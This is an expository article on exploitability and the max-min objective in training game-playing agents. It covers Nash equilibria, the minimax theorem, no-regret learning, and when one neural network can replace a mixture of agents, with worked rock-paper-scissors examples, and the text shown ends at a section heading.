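# Least-exploitable strategies and the max-min objective in population-based game training

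## What does it mean for a strategy to be exploitable?

A strategy's exploitability is the most an opponent can win from it, minus the most an opponent can win from perfect play. The term is used in the theory of two-player zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Researchers who train computer programs to play these games use exploitability to measure quality, because a win record depends on which opponents the program faced. They also try to minimize it in training. A program that trains only against its current self (self-play) may learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. Many developers therefore train against a population of opponents and look for the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. This goal is called the max-min objective, and a strategy that achieves it is least exploitable.

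### Payoffs

Suppose v and w are two players, human or machine. The payoff function φ(v, w) gives the expected result for v against w: above zero if v tends to win, below zero if v tends to lose. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, built their account of training on this function and on one property of it, antisymmetry:

φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

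The payoff is antisymmetric, meaning φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), so w loses whatever v wins. Setting w equal to v gives φ(v, v) = 0, so a player breaks even on average against a copy of itself. Antisymmetry also requires that both sides face the same rules. Chess isn't antisymmetric as it stands, because White moves first, but it becomes antisymmetric if a coin toss decides who plays White.

The scale of φ is a matter of choice. If P is the probability that v beats w, then P − ½ is antisymmetric, and so is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)); Balduzzi and colleagues mention both. A simpler scale counts a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. On that scale rock-paper-scissors has the following matrix, where each entry is the payoff to the player who chose the row:

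| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

### Mixtures, best responses and equilibrium

A pure strategy, such as "always play rock", involves no chance. A mixture is a probability distribution over strategies, from which the player draws one at the start of each game. The payoff of one mixture against another is the average of the matrix entries, each weighted by the probability that the two players draw that pair of strategies.

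Players mix strategies to avoid being predictable. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives the examples of a penalty kick and a tennis serve, where players commit to a movement before they see what the other side does. A kicker who always shoots left will soon face a goalkeeper who always dives there.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given opponent. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, and scissors earns −½ + ¼ = −¼, so paper is the best response. No mixture can do better, because its payoff is an average of those three numbers and cannot exceed the largest of them. This holds generally, so to find the most that anyone can win from a strategy, it is enough to check the pure replies.

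A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever moves the two players choose, at least one of them could do better by switching. If both players instead draw uniformly from the three moves, every reply earns 0 on average, so neither has a reason to change. Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players may mix their strategies in this way.

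*Student of Games* (2021) points out that if a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the players can take their strategies from different ones and still be in equilibrium. A strategy can therefore be called an equilibrium strategy without specifying which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. By the minimax theorem, each player can also guarantee themselves a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, which is zero if the game is symmetric.

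### Agents and populations

In this field the player is usually a reinforcement learning agent, a neural network that maps what the player has seen so far to a probability for each available move. This mapping is the agent's policy. During training the agent plays many games, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make moves that led to higher rewards more likely. Balduzzi and colleagues treat every setting of the weights as one strategy, so the "game" φ depends on the network's design as well as the rules.

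A policy can randomise over moves within a game, or a mixture can randomise over whole agents before the game begins. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses deterministic agents, so each agent is a pure strategy and all the mixing happens between agents. For example, suppose one network always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each of them alone loses to any opponent who has noticed its habit. But if one of the three is chosen with equal probability before every game, no opponent can expect to win more games than it loses.

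Those three networks form a population, a finite set of trained agents. Playing every member against every other gives a table of payoffs called the evaluation matrix, which for this population is the rock-paper-scissors matrix above. A population can have different roles. In an example from Garnelo and colleagues, an agent is trained for an online gaming league. The agents it practises against are its trainers, and the agents its developers judge it against are its evaluators. The learner may also be a population, since the league entry may be a mixture. One set of agents often fills more than one of these roles.

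### When "better" depends on the opponent

In some games all this machinery is unnecessary. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if there is a rating f for which

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

If agent v's payoff against agent w is f(v) − f(w), one number per agent is enough to determine the result of every match. The choice of training opponent doesn't change which agent is best, because w contributes only a constant and v always does better by raising f(v). The Elo system in chess similarly passes the difference between two ratings through an S-shaped curve to get a probability of winning.

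A looser definition of transitivity considers only which player is favored in each pairing, not by how much. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) call a game fully transitive if, whenever A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A also beats C more than half the time. Elo can misrank players even in a fully transitive game. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. The correct order is A, B, C. But in a tournament where each pair plays the same number of games, B wins more games than A because it beats C so often, and Elo ranks B first.

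Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive under either definition. A rating would have to place paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors, which is impossible. In a non-transitive game like this one, which agent is better depends on the opponent. The extreme case is a cyclic game, which Balduzzi and colleagues define as one where every agent's payoff averages to zero over all opponents, as each row of the matrix above does. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

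Most real games seem to have both transitive and cyclic elements. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go-playing programs and in records of human chess, the game for which Arpad Elo designed his ratings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when cycles are present, the long-run behaviour of Elo ratings depends on how often each pair of players meets. For example, rock will get a high rating if it mostly plays scissors.

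Recent contests between language models suggest that a model's average result over all opponents is a poor guide to how it will do against a particular one. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with about 20,000 hands for each pair. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin in chips won, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ranked two places higher. Grok 4 came third with a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, helped by heavy wins such as the 90% of matches it took from GPT-5 mini. Chips and matches measure different things, so these results do not prove that there is a cycle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger leaderboard, covering 39 models and ten games. It assumes that a single strength can describe each model, and lists that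 assumption among its limitations. In the leaderboard's first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, 247 and 243, although Opus won their meetings at most of the board games and Sol won at poker and bargaining.

This difference matters more for training than for ranking. In a game where ratings alone predict the results, a player who gets slightly better against one opponent gets better, or at least no worse, against all the others. In a non-transitive game, the same improvement can make the player worse against other opponents. As Garnelo and colleagues put it, "training against rock makes you more like paper", and so worse against scissors.

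### The exploitability of one strategy

A measure that does not depend on the choice of opponent has to take all opponents into account. One way is to assume the worst. Write f(v) from now on for the worst-case payoff of v, the minimum of φ(v, w) over every possible opponent w. (The letter is the same as for a rating, but this f exists in every game, transitive or not.) The exploitability of v is the distance by which this falls short of the value of the game, the definition that Ganzfried gives for a single strategy:

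exploitability of v = value of the game − f(v)

In a symmetric game the value is zero, so the exploitability of v is −f(v), the most that any opponent can win from v on average. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock loses 1 per game to an opponent who always plays paper, so its worst-case payoff is −1 and its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in that game.

For rock-paper-scissors it is possible to write down the answer for every strategy at once. Let a player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who always plays paper earns r − s, one who always plays scissors earns p − r, and one who always plays rock earns s − p. Since some pure reply is always a best response,

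exploitability = the largest of r − s, p − r and s − p

The mixture with half its weight on rock and a quarter on each of the others has exploitability ¼. An even split between rock and paper has exploitability ½. The three differences always add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero. Exploitability is therefore zero only when r = p = s, so the uniform mixture is the game's only unexploitable strategy. It prevents an opponent from gaining an advantage, but it also averages zero against an opponent who always plays rock.

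The value of the game matters more when the two seats are unequal. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed it for several small board games in which each player's moves are hidden from the other. In one of them, Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board, the value to the first player is 1, a certain win. Every strategy for the second player therefore has a worst-case payoff of −1. None of these strategies is exploitable, because −1 is also the value of the game to the second player. Without subtracting the value, we would count the seat's disadvantage as a weakness of the strategy.

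### Pairs of strategies, and why published figures differ

Training often produces two strategies, one for each seat, and papers then report one figure for the pair. Let u(σ₁, σ₂) be the payoff to the first player when the players use σ₁ and σ₂, and let V be the value of the game to that player. The first strategy falls short by V − min u(σ₁, ·), where the minimum runs over all replies by the second player. The second falls short by max u(·, σ₂) − V. Adding the two gives

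max u(·, σ₂) − min u(σ₁, ·)

and V has dropped out. This is useful, because finding V is in general as hard as solving the game, whereas the sum needs only two best responses, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. Even those are out of reach in the largest games. An exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

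The same sum arises in another way: ask how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, and add the two gains. Most researchers call this total NashConv. Beyond that point usage splits. Kubíček and colleagues report the sum and remark that it is "sometimes called exploitability"; *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) does call it that. Rudolph and colleagues halve it, as do *Student of Games* and *Approximate exploitability*. Ganzfried takes the larger of the two gains and keeps the sum as a separate quantity, which is smoother to optimise. The choice changes the numbers even in rock-paper-scissors:

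| Pair of strategies | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Sum | Half the sum | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, rock | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, uniform | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Rock, scissors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform, uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three conventions give zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Away from zero, the sum is always twice the average, and the larger gain can lie anywhere from the average to the sum. If the first player plays rock and the second plays scissors, the second loses 1 per game and could win 1 by switching to paper, a gain of 2, while the first cannot do better. The average gain is then 1, even though one player could gain 2. This is why *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026), which uses the average, warns that a pair with exploitability ε is only a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, in which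 a single player may still gain up to 2ε by switching. Measured against the value of the game instead of the current score, rock and scissors each fall short by 1, so the larger shortfall is 1, whereas the larger gain was 2.

Halving is useful because, when both players in a symmetric game use the same strategy, half the sum equals that strategy's exploitability as defined above, which is 1 for rock and 0 for the uniform mixture. OpenSpiel, a widely used software library for research on games, reports NashConv, so *StratFormer* (2026) halves OpenSpiel's figures to get exploitability.

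Exploitability figures also depend on the units used. On the scale P − ½, always playing rock has an exploitability of ½ instead of 1, although the strategy is the same. Poker papers may use thousandths of a blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. When Walton and Lisy (2021) tried to reproduce published results in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, they found some reported in NashConv, some in exploitability and some possibly in poker units, so they had to convert them all to one measure before comparing them. An exploitability of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another may describe equally exploitable agents, so readers need to convert such figures to the same measure too.

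## Why does the best worst-case payoff give the least exploitable strategy?

Garnelo and colleagues score an agent v by its worst-case payoff f(v), the minimum of φ(v, w) over all opponents w. An agent's exploitability is the value of the game minus f(v). Since the value of the game is the same for every agent, any increase in f(v) lowers exploitability by the same amount, and the agent with the highest f(v) is the least exploitable.

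Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a mixture with an exploitability of 0. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, and not from the identity above alone.

### A game with unequal stakes

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the uniform mixture looks like the obvious choice, so the game is a poor illustration of what the worst-case criterion does. Suppose instead that rock beats scissors for 2 points, while the other two wins still pay 1:

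| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Rock earns (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 per game against opponents who play the three moves equally often, while paper earns 0 and scissors loses 1/3. A developer who ranked agents by their average result would choose rock. But rock's worst-case payoff is −1, and any opponent who notices that the agent always plays rock can force that result by playing paper.

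Now let a player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The player's payoff is

- p − 2s against rock
- s − r against paper
- 2r − p against scissors

and the worst-case payoff is the smallest of the three. For the uniform mixture they are −1/3, 0 and 1/3, so its worst case is −1/3. For the mixture (¼, ½, ¼) all three are 0.

No strategy has a worst-case payoff above 0. The first payoff, the third, and twice the second always add up to 0, so the three payoffs can't all be positive. If the smallest is 0, all of them are 0, which requires s = r and p = 2r. So (¼, ½, ¼) is the only strategy with a worst-case payoff of 0.

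| Strategy | Average against a uniform field | Worst-case payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1/3 | −2 | 2 |
| Uniform mixture | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| (¼, ½, ¼) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the reward for winning with rock makes the least exploitable strategy play rock less often, a quarter of the time instead of a third. The probabilities have to remove the opponent's opportunities, and the opponent now has more to gain from rock, so the player needs more paper and less scissors.

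### The minimax theorem

Suppose the first player has to announce a mixture σ before the second player chooses a mixture τ. The second player learns the probabilities but not which strategy the draw will produce. If u(σ, τ) is the first player's expected payoff, the best that the first player can secure is

max-min = max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ)

If the second player has to announce first, the first player can get

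min-max = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ)

Announcing a pure strategy first is usually a handicap. For example, anyone who has to announce a move in rock-paper-scissors loses. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains that von Neumann's theorem is significant because it shows that this handicap disappears once players can use mixed strategies. With mixed strategies, max-min equals min-max in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and this common amount is the value of the game, V. The French mathematician Émile Borel had posed the problem, and according to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, he also communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

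Half of the theorem is easy. Let σ* be the first player's best announcement and τ* the second player's. If they meet, the first player gets at least max-min, because σ* guarantees that much against anyone. The first player also gets at most min-max, because τ* never concedes more. Therefore

max-min ≤ u(σ*, τ*) ≤ min-max

The same argument works if the players may use only pure strategies, or only strategies that some network can represent, as long as the best announcements exist. The converse, that max-min is never smaller than min-max, is harder to prove and depends on mixing.

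In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, so each can guarantee whatever the other can. This makes min-max equal to −max-min. If min-max also equals max-min, both are zero, so the value of the game is zero.

### A proof by repeated play

The difficult half has many proofs. The one in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) is useful here because it also shows how to find a nearly unexploitable strategy. In this proof, a learner plays the game repeatedly, adjusts its mixture after each round, and ends up with small regret.

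Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the total loss of the best single action, chosen in hindsight and used in every round. In an example from Zhao and de Raaij's *Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning* (2026), a learner has losses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 over three rounds, or 1.8 in total. The best single action would have had losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.9 in total. The learner's average regret is therefore (1.8 − 0.9)/3 = 0.3 per round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

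A no-regret algorithm has to randomise. Suppose there are two actions, and an opponent who can predict the learner's choice always gives that action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner then loses 1 in every round. The two losses add up to 1 per round, so one of the actions has an average loss of at most ½. The learner's average regret therefore never falls below ½.

Freund and Schapire's algorithm gives each pure strategy an initial weight of 1. In each round, the learner plays each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. It then observes the loss, from 0 to 1, that each strategy would have incurred, and multiplies that strategy's weight by β raised to that loss, where β is between 0 and 1.

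In the game with unequal stakes, for example, the learner starts with the uniform mixture, and the opponent's best reply is rock. Against rock, the learner's rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1 and −2, which become losses of ½, ¼ and 1 on the new scale. With β = ½, the weights become 0.71, 0.84 and 0.50, so the learner next plays rock 35% of the time, paper 41% and scissors 24%. This update raises its worst-case payoff from −0.33 to −0.10. The opponent's best reply is now paper, so the next update will use the learner's losses against paper.

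Freund and Schapire proved that, with a suitable β, the average regret after T rounds in a game with n pure strategies for the learner is at most

Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T

Suppose the first player uses this algorithm for T rounds in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1. In each round t, the first player announces a mixture σₜ, and the second player answers with a best response τₜ. Let U be the first player's average payoff over all rounds.

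1. U is at most max-min. In each round the first player gets the worst-case payoff of σₜ, and no mixture has a worst-case payoff above max-min.
2. The best single action in hindsight would have earned at least min-max on average. Facing τ₁, τ₂ and so on in turn gives the same average as facing one mixture τ̄ that picks a round at random and plays what the second player did in that round. A best response to any mixture earns at least min-max.
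3. U falls short of that best single action by at most Δ.

Putting these together gives

min-max − Δ ≤ U ≤ max-min

so the gap between min-max and max-min is at most Δ. But the gap is a fixed number, and Δ gets as close to zero as we like when T grows. The gap must therefore be zero, which completes the proof. The reasoning can also run the other way: *No Regret Algorithms from the Min Max Theorem* (2020) starts from the minimax theorem and constructs a no-regret algorithm from it.

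### How exploitable is the average strategy?

The same argument limits the exploitability of the first player's average strategy σ̄, which picks one of the T rounds at random and plays that round's mixture. The second player had a separate best response to each σₜ but must use a single reply to σ̄, so the worst-case payoff of σ̄ is at least U. Since U is at least V − Δ, the exploitability of σ̄ is at most Δ.

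If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, about 22,200 rounds are enough to guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 or less. A game with a million pure strategies needs only about 280,000 rounds for the same guarantee, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the general rule that the number of rounds grows with (log n)/ε², where n is the number of pure strategies and ε is the permitted error, so halving ε requires four times as many rounds.

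If both players use no-regret algorithms, their regrets give the exploitability of the pair directly. The first player's average regret is max u(·, τ̄) − U, and the second player's is U − min u(σ̄, ·). Adding them cancels U and leaves

max u(·, τ̄) − min u(σ̄, ·)

which is exactly NashConv, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. *Acceleration through Optimistic No-Regret Dynamics* (2018) has a version of this result in which some rounds count more than others.

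These guarantees apply to the average strategy. The mixture the learner uses in the last round may be much more exploitable. To play the average strategy, a developer must be able to reproduce the learner's strategies from earlier rounds. If the learner is a neural network, the developer can save copies of it during training and draw one before each game. These copies form a population.

For a small game, linear programming can find the mixture without repeated play, by maximising a number v under the condition that the mixture earns at least v against every pure reply. Freund and Schapire list the difficulties with this approach: the payoff table may be unknown or too large, and the opponent may not be trying hard to win, in which case a different strategy could earn much more than the value of the game.

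### Max-min strategies and equilibrium strategies

The minimax theorem also implies that in two-player zero-sum games, the max-min strategies are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies, even though the two are defined differently. A max-min strategy gives a player the best payoff against the worst possible opponent, while an equilibrium strategy is a best response to what the other player actually does.

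Suppose first that (σ, τ) is an equilibrium. Since σ is a best response to τ, the payoff u(σ, τ) is the most any strategy can get against τ, so it is at least min-max. Since τ is a best response to σ, this payoff is also the least σ can get, so it is at most max-min. But max-min cannot exceed min-max, so all three are equal. The worst-case payoff of σ is therefore max-min, the highest any strategy can achieve.

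For the other direction, let σ be any max-min strategy and τ any strategy that holds the first player to the min-max value. By the minimax theorem, σ guarantees the first player at least V and τ holds the first player to at most V, so the first player's payoff is exactly V when σ meets τ. The same bounds prevent either player from gaining by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Because this argument works for any max-min σ and any such τ, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium.

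In a symmetric game, a max-min strategy guarantees a payoff of zero to either player, so the two players are in equilibrium when both use it. In the game with unequal stakes, for instance, that strategy is (¼, ½, ¼). Because both players can use the same strategy, Garnelo and colleagues can describe the best mixture of a population with a single distribution when the population plays against itself.

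The connection holds even where the minimax theorem fails. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that for any family of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium exists exactly when max-min equals min-max. They also prove that if the two values differ by at most ε, there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching, and that if such a pair exists, the values differ by at most 2ε.

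### Why one deterministic agent is not enough

Without mixed strategies, every move in rock-paper-scissors has a worst-case payoff of −1, so max-min is −1. The player can beat any move the opponent announces, so min-max is +1. The gap of 2 is the difference in payoff between announcing second and announcing first. If rock beat scissors for 2 instead of 1, neither value would change, because a player who has to announce a move would avoid scissors.

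Maximising f over pure strategies still finds the least exploitable pure strategy, but this doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, where all three pure strategies are equally exploitable. Mixing them equally reduces exploitability from 1 to 0.

Some games don't need mixtures. If ratings alone determine the results, the agent with the highest rating never has a negative payoff, so it is unexploitable on its own. In chess, the players see the whole board and take turns, so perfect play can be deterministic and doesn't need a mixture either. But chess programs don't play perfectly, and a set of them can contain cycles. If a developer can choose only from such a set, a mixture may be less exploitable than any single program.

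This matters for reading the objective of Garnelo and colleagues. They write it as

max over v of min over w of φ(v, w)

where v and w are both agents in the space A, and they use deterministic agents. If A contains only deterministic agents, the formula asks for the best single agent, and its answer in rock-paper-scissors is −1. Yet they describe the goal as finding the least exploitable population. To match that description, the maximum has to range over mixtures:

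max over λ of min over w of Σᵢ λᵢ φ(vᵢ, w)

Here λᵢ is the probability of drawing agent vᵢ before the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the best worst-case payoff is 0. The minimum can still be taken over single agents, because some single agent is always a best response to a fixed mixture.

The formula for a single agent suits methods that train one main agent against a set of opponents. In their experiments, Garnelo and colleagues instead train all the members of a population together. They then compare two trained populations by the equilibrium payoff of a game in which each side plays a mixture of its own members. A population can therefore score well even if each member is easy to beat on its own.

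### When can one network replace a mixture?

A single policy that chooses its moves at random can sometimes replace a whole population. In a single game of rock-paper-scissors, picking uniformly among three deterministic networks, one for each move, is the same as using one network that plays each move with probability 1/3. This equivalence is less simple in longer games.

Suppose one agent plays rock in both rounds of a two-round match, another plays paper in both, and a developer draws one of them with equal probability. A single network can imitate this mixture by picking rock or paper with equal probability in the first round and repeating that move in the second. To do this, it needs a memory of its first move. If it picked at random again in the second round, it would play rock and then paper a quarter of the time, which neither agent would ever do.

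In general, the single network should give more weight to the agents that would have made the moves it has made so far. Let ρᵢ be the probability that agent i would have made all of those moves, given what it saw, and let πᵢ(a) be the probability that it would now choose action a. The network should choose a with probability

Σᵢ λᵢ ρᵢ πᵢ(a) / Σᵢ λᵢ ρᵢ

For deterministic agents, each ρᵢ is 0 or 1, so the network averages only over the agents that would have made the same moves so far.

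Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this replacement always works if the players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen or done. A behavioural strategy is a policy that randomises separately at each decision. In the version of Kuhn's theorem given in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixture of plans has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability as the mixture does.

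Tewolde and colleagues use a penalty shoot-out to show what can go wrong without perfect recall. The shooter picks a direction before the whistle and again just before the kick, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If the shooter picks a side at random each time, the choices differ half the time. If the shooter always picks left, the goalkeeper can always dive left. With behavioural strategies, max-min is 0 and min-max is 1, so the game has no equilibrium. If the shooter instead draws a whole plan, "left both times" or "right both times", with equal probability, max-min equals min-max and the game has an equilibrium.

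But drawing a whole plan requires a kind of memory, because the shooter has to know at the second decision which plan was drawn. For that reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude such mixtures from their analysis of forgetful players, and *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) treats behavioural strategies as the more natural choice for such players.

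Developers sometimes make game-playing programs forget on purpose. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em discarded unimportant details of earlier play to make room for a more detailed model of the current situation. A team whose members cannot communicate also behaves like one forgetful player, since each member acts without knowing what the others have just done. Finding good strategies for such players is difficult. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that a forgetful player's max-min strategy may require irrational probabilities even if every payoff is rational. Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is hard even to tell a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium from one that has no approximate equilibrium. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP does.

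A simple way to let a forgetful network coordinate its decisions is to draw a random number before the game and show it to the network at every decision. The forgetful shooter could go left both times if the number is below ½ and right both times otherwise. AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, has an input of this kind. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) says that the input represents how to begin constructing units and buildings, and that the program samples it from the openings of expert human players. One network can therefore contain many different game plans.

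### Games with infinitely many strategies

Von Neumann's theorem covers finite games, but a network has infinitely many possible weight settings. If the agents are deterministic and the game is finite, these settings still produce only finitely many strategies, because two networks that always choose the same moves are the same strategy and a finite game allows only finitely many ways of choosing moves. There are infinitely many strategies if the networks output probabilities, or if a move is a continuous quantity such as an angle or an amount of money.

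Glicksberg's 1952 theorem extends the result to many of these cases. If the strategy sets are compact and the payoff changes continuously with the strategies, then max-min equals min-max, provided that players may mix over the infinite sets. A set of lists of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its own limits. Networks with bounded weights and smoothly varying move probabilities satisfy both conditions in a finite game, so the least exploitable mixture of them also has an exploitability of zero if opponents come from the same set of networks.

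Both conditions matter. In the larger number game, which Holzman uses as a standard counterexample, each player names a positive whole number and the larger one wins. The second player can answer any mixture the first player announces with a number so large that the first player's draw will almost certainly be smaller. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, max-min is 0 and min-max is 1, even with mixtures, so every strategy is as exploitable as it could be.

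In a game where every outcome is a win or a loss, removing some of the players' strategies gives smaller games. Holzman proved that max-min equals min-max in all of these smaller games exactly when none of them is a copy of the larger number game. Hanneke, Livni and Moran had proved this earlier, in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021), under an extra condition on the complexity of the payoff table. They also point out that the players may be able to approach the value but not reach it. Such a game has no least exploitable strategy, because for every strategy there is another that is less exploitable.

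Discontinuous payoffs can cause trouble even if the strategies are bounded. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which the first player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and the second player chooses a number y in the same range. The first player gets

- 1 if y < x or y > x + ½
- −1 if x < y < x + ½
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½

The Sion–Wolfe game is less artificial than it looks. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) note in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* that it can represent a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. This version has two battlefields, on which one commander has a head start.

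The first player's best mixture plays 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability and guarantees 1/3. The second player's best mixture plays ¼ with probability 1/7, ½ with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7, and it limits the first player to 3/7. Neither player can improve on these guarantees, so max-min is 1/3, min-max is 3/7, and the game has no value. Each player still has a least exploitable strategy, meaning one with the best worst case. But NashConv for any pair of strategies is at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, or about 0.095, so no training method could bring it to zero. The ties cause this gap, because if the rules gave every tie to the same player, Glicksberg's theorem would apply and the game would have a value.

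Aspect and Ewerhart tried to avoid the problem by allowing only finitely many numbers, in evenly spaced grids, but the answer depended on the details of the grid. If the grid divides the range into an even number of steps, the value is 2/5, between max-min and min-max. With an odd number of steps, it is 3/7. Small adjustments to the payoffs, which become negligible as the grid gets finer, produce 2/5, 1/3 or even ½, which is higher than min-max in the original game.

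Strategies that are unexploitable on their own grids can also converge to one that does not have the best worst-case payoff in the continuous game. As the even grids become finer, the first player's optimal strategy approaches a mixture that plays 0 and ½ with probability 1/5 each and 1 with probability 3/5. In the continuous game, an opponent who always plays 1 holds this mixture to a payoff of 1/5, well below the 1/3 that the first player could have guaranteed.

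### Can a single network of limited size be enough?

The equilibrium that Glicksberg's theorem guarantees is still a mixture over networks, and training usually produces one network at a time. Gidel and colleagues asked when a single pair of networks can come close to an equilibrium. This is hard because the payoff is an irregular function of the weights. For example, averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper does not produce a network that plays each half the time, and the averaged network may play badly.

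They avoid this problem by analyzing what the networks do instead of their weights. A network that turns a random input into a strategy defines a probability distribution over strategies. Averaging two such distributions gives a mixture, and its payoff is the average of their payoffs. The game is therefore as well-behaved over distributions as a finite game with mixed strategies. The proof then has three steps.

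First, we let each player mix over all the networks of a given size. Under mild conditions, the resulting game has a value.

The second step is to show that a finite mixture comes within ε of that value. The number of networks it needs is at most roughly proportional to the number of weights in each network and to 1/ε². This bound can be very large, but Gidel and colleagues expect much smaller mixtures to be enough in practice.

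The third step is to fit the mixture into one larger network. Suppose each small network takes a random number between 0 and 1 as its input. A larger network can divide that range into equal intervals and reproduce a different small network on each, so the random input decides which one plays. Gidel and colleagues show that, for K networks with p weights each, K(p + 6) ReLU units are enough to reproduce the equal mixture almost exactly. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

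Together these steps give the limited-capacity minimax theorem, which says that there is a pair of large networks such that no small network can gain more than about ε against either of them. Imitating a mixture of about q/ε² networks with q weights each takes about q²/ε² weights, so a network with p weights can have this guarantee against opponents with about ε√p weights. If p is a million and ε is 0.1, the opponents can have roughly 100 weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor.

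This is a weaker guarantee than low exploitability in the usual sense. The worst-case payoff f(v) takes the minimum over all possible opponents, including networks as large as the agent, while the theorem covers only much smaller networks. An opponent of equal size might still find a weakness. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them.

Gidel and colleagues did find good weights by training in one small case, a version of Colonel Blotto with three battlefields, equal armies and smoothed payoffs. They trained two networks against each other, each with four hidden layers of 16 units and 16 random inputs. To measure exploitability, they sampled 5,000 of an agent's troop allocations and used gradient ascent to search for the best reply to that sample. Averaged over 40 runs, the reply's winnings fell during training. The agents learned not to divide their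 troops evenly or put them all on one battlefield, since both allocations lose to an opponent who concentrates on two battlefields. In this game, at least, a single network could replace a mixture even though it had 16 random inputs and the proof covers only networks with one.

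## Why is the max-min objective hard to optimise directly?

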